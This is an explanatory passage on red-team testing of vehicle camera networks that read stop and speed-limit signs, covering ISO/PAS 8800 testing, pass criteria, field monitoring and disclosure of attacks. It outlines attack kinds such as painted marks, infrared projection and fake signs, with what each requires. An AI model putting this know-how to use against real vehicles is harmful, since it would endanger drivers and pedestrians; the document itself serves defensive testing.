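Red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker, searches directly for the worst case. Repeated trials can limit the estimated success rate of one search method, but not of attacks in general. If a fixed search, run separately on 60 randomly chosen signs, succeeds on none of them, then with 95 per cent confidence it would succeed on at most about 5 per cent of such signs. A better search might succeed on all of them. Testers should therefore also run their search on a network with a known weakness. If it finds nothing there either, its failure to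 find an attack on the car is little evidence that the car is secure.

### Where attack tests fit in the ISO/PAS 8800 example

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI safety in road vehicles. The example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), follows a stop-sign detection network from its first requirement to its final test. It does not cover attacks, but they could be included at several points.

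Safety engineers start with the number of stop signs that a car may safely miss per 1,000 miles and derive requirements for the network from it. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections.

A network can meet a requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames on average even if an attack makes it miss one sign completely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and records about 173 frames. Missing 5 per cent of these, about nine frames, is harmless if the misses are scattered. But a network that detected 19 signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth would also average 95 per cent. Attacks produce this second kind of failure, so attack tests need a requirement for each sign as well as an average over all frames.

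Hawkins then turns the requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which falls when the network misses signs, reports false ones or locates them inaccurately. The score must be at least 0.90 across a list of conditions: rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage, and objects covering up to half the sign. Some inconspicuous attacks already fall under damage or covering. A carmaker could add infrared light and pulsed lamps to the list.

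ISO/PAS 8800 gives testers a reason to include published attacks in their tests. They must choose test cases using an appropriate mix of recognised methods, one of which is "error guessing based on knowledge or experience", and published attacks are an obvious source of such knowledge. If the network fails such a test, its developers must report the weakness to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add another sensor or restrict where the system operates.

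People who did not develop the network prepare the pictures for the final tests, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Engineers then increase artificial haze step by step. The chosen network's score stays above 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on their scale. They could test infrared light the same way, once with random patterns and once with patterns that a red team designed against this network. The difference between the two results would show how much an attacker gains by designing patterns instead of using random ones.

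The pictures in Hawkins's example come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. Hawkins therefore removes signs that do not apply in Britain and adds artificial rain where there are too few rainy pictures. An attack test needs the same care in choosing data, because the attack results of Pavlitska and colleagues differed greatly between German and US training signs.

### Testing a speed limit reader

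A hypothetical car illustrates how these elements work together. Its camera reads speed limit signs, its cruise control adopts the limit, and the driver must watch the road. The thresholds are examples, not recommendations.

The hazard is that the car reads a 50 km/h sign as 80 and speeds up. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver takes one second to react, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car stops just in time. At 80 km/h, it has only about 8 metres left when braking starts and hits the pedestrian at about 72 km/h.

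A sign that the network cannot read can be as dangerous as one it misreads. Xu and colleagues call an input an *uncertainty example* if people can read it easily but the network is unsure. If a car comes from an 80 km/h road and ignores an unclear 50 sign, it continues at 80. The test team therefore counts signs the network rejects as well as those it misreads.

Security engineers usually rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. For attacks on perception systems, they should rate designing the attack separately from using it, because someone with no expertise can copy a finished design.

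| Attack | What it requires | What remains afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up a genuine-looking 80 sign | A sign and a few minutes at the roadside | The false sign | Test the whole car |
| Put marks on the 50 sign | A design that works on this network | The marks | Test the network and the car |
| Project infrared light onto the sign | Specialist equipment, a suitable design and a camera without a filter | Nothing on the sign | Test both, mainly in dim light |
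| Change pixel values inside the car | Access to the car's electronics | Possibly traces in the logs | Pass to the cyber security team, and use as a measurement |

The table includes the false sign because of Gilmer and colleagues' objection. Making a car resistant to infrared light adds little security if the car still follows any sign someone hangs on a post.

The test team chooses which changes to test, including natural wear, printed marks, infrared patterns and small pixel changes, and sets limits for each, such as the share of the sign that marks may cover. It also keeps one kind of change secret from the developers. Gilmer and colleagues recommend this because defences often work only against the attacks their designers had in mind. They tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its stated limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background, without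 keeping to that limit, the defended network got every digit wrong.

The team first measures the network's accuracy on unaltered signs, then on random changes of each kind, and finally runs an adaptive search with full access to the network. It records how often the network reads a 50 sign as an 80 separately from other mistakes. It also tests the network with plain random noise, which is an easy check on any defence. Ford and colleagues found that several defences that had failed against attacks also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images.

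Test pictures must go through the same processing as pictures in the car. In one test by Ford and colleagues, a network correctly classified 57 per cent of noisy pictures but only 10 per cent of similar pictures saved as compressed files, although people could hardly see the difference.

To test the whole car, the team drives it past the most damaging signs from the network tests on a closed track, in daylight and at dusk, at normal approach speeds. The team records the speed limit the car displays and the speed it sets, and clears the car's memory of signs between runs. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 runs with one car. At that pace, 300 runs would take more than 14 hours, or about five afternoons if the team kept to the three-hour window of similar sunlight that Wang and colleagues used.

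Suppose the red team finds an infrared pattern that makes the network read a 50 speed limit sign as 80 at dusk. The engineers could add a filter that blocks infrared, but the camera needs infrared for night vision. Instead, they let the car raise its speed only if a stored map also gives the higher limit. The network still misreads the sign, but the car no longer speeds up. The red team then attacks the new design, including the satellite positioning that tells the car where it is on the map.

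Before the final tests, the team agrees on three conditions for passing. Accuracy on unaltered signs must not fall. The car must drive past 300 different altered signs, chosen at random within the stated limits, without once exceeding the true speed limit because of a sign. A red team with full knowledge of the system, given 20 working days, must not find a repeatable way to make the car speed up.

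If the car passes, the safety case could claim that printed marks and infrared light on signs do not make the car exceed the speed limit on roads where the mapped limit is correct. The table sets out the evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean runs, each past a different sign | A failure rate of at most 1 per cent for signs chosen the same way | Signs that an attacker chooses because they work |
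| Search on the network alone, which still turns 50 into 80 | The claim depends on the map, not on the network | Roads where the map is missing or wrong |
| 20 days of red-team work without success | Resistance to a team with these skills and this much time | More time or a new method |

The claim does not cover false low speed limits, which the car still obeys because they might mark real roadworks. The safety case needs a separate argument about sudden braking, with its own tests.

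### After a software update and on the road

Retraining the network can undo these results. Rerunning the old attack pictures is quick and shows whether known weaknesses have returned, but the team also has to repeat the search, because the retrained network has different weak points. Wicker and colleagues' search took about 0.3 seconds per picture, so a carmaker could run something similar on thousands of signs after every retraining. The team needs to repeat track tests only when the camera, the map rule or the type of network changes, or when the automated results get worse.

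Cars in use can supply evidence that test tracks cannot. Whenever the camera reads a different speed limit from the one on the map, the car could save a short clip and report the location. Suppose this normally happens once in every 1,000 times a car passes a sign, but one evening 5 of the 20 cars that pass a particular sign report it. If the reports were independent, the chance of this would be far below one in a billion, so something at that sign must be affecting the cars. It may be a new limit, a branch blocking the sign or an attack, and the clips should help to tell which.

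Comparing camera types would also help. If only cars whose cameras lack an infrared filter misread the sign, and only after dark, investigators would know to look for an infrared light source. An attack on a single car would leave no such cluster of errors. The clips also show public streets, so the carmaker needs rules on who may see them and how long to keep them.

Carmakers should use these reports to improve their training data. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to consider weaknesses they observe in use when they update their datasets. A clip of a sign that fooled five cars is more useful for this than another thousand pictures of clean signs.

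### Publishing attack details

Testers need published attacks, but publication also helps imitators. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues chose had public code, so they rebuilt each one from its paper and consulted the original researchers. Two rebuilt attacks came within about 3 percentage points of the published success rates. The third succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with a published rate of 60.5 per cent. If a rebuilt attack fails on a car, a tester without the original code cannot be sure whether the car is robust or the copy is poor.

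The case against publishing attacks is stronger for cars than for most software. Anyone with a printer can use a finished attack design without expertise. A flaw in a website can often be fixed within days, but a car with a vulnerable camera may stay on the road for ten years, and a software update can't add an infrared filter that the camera lacks.

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on the roof of a parking structure, where nobody on a public road could see the altered signs. They told the makers of all four cars about the results, including those whose cars had resisted every attack. They agreed with the companies not to reveal exactly which cars they had tested, but said they would release their code and data. Other researchers will be able to build on the work, but owners of the one vulnerable model cannot find out from the paper that their car has a problem.

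A reasonable compromise is for researchers to tell the maker first and set a publication date. They then publish how the attack works, how often it succeeded and how they tested it, but give working patterns only to carmakers, authorities and test laboratories. Authorities should know which models are affected, even if the public does not, because they cannot otherwise check whether the maker has fixed them. The publication date should depend on the repair needed, since replacing a camera takes much longer than updating software.

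A carmaker that wants to hear about such weaknesses before an attacker uses them has to include attacks that deceive cameras in its reporting programme for software flaws. Tesla's programme excluded such attacks when Feldman and colleagues reported the effect of emergency lights.
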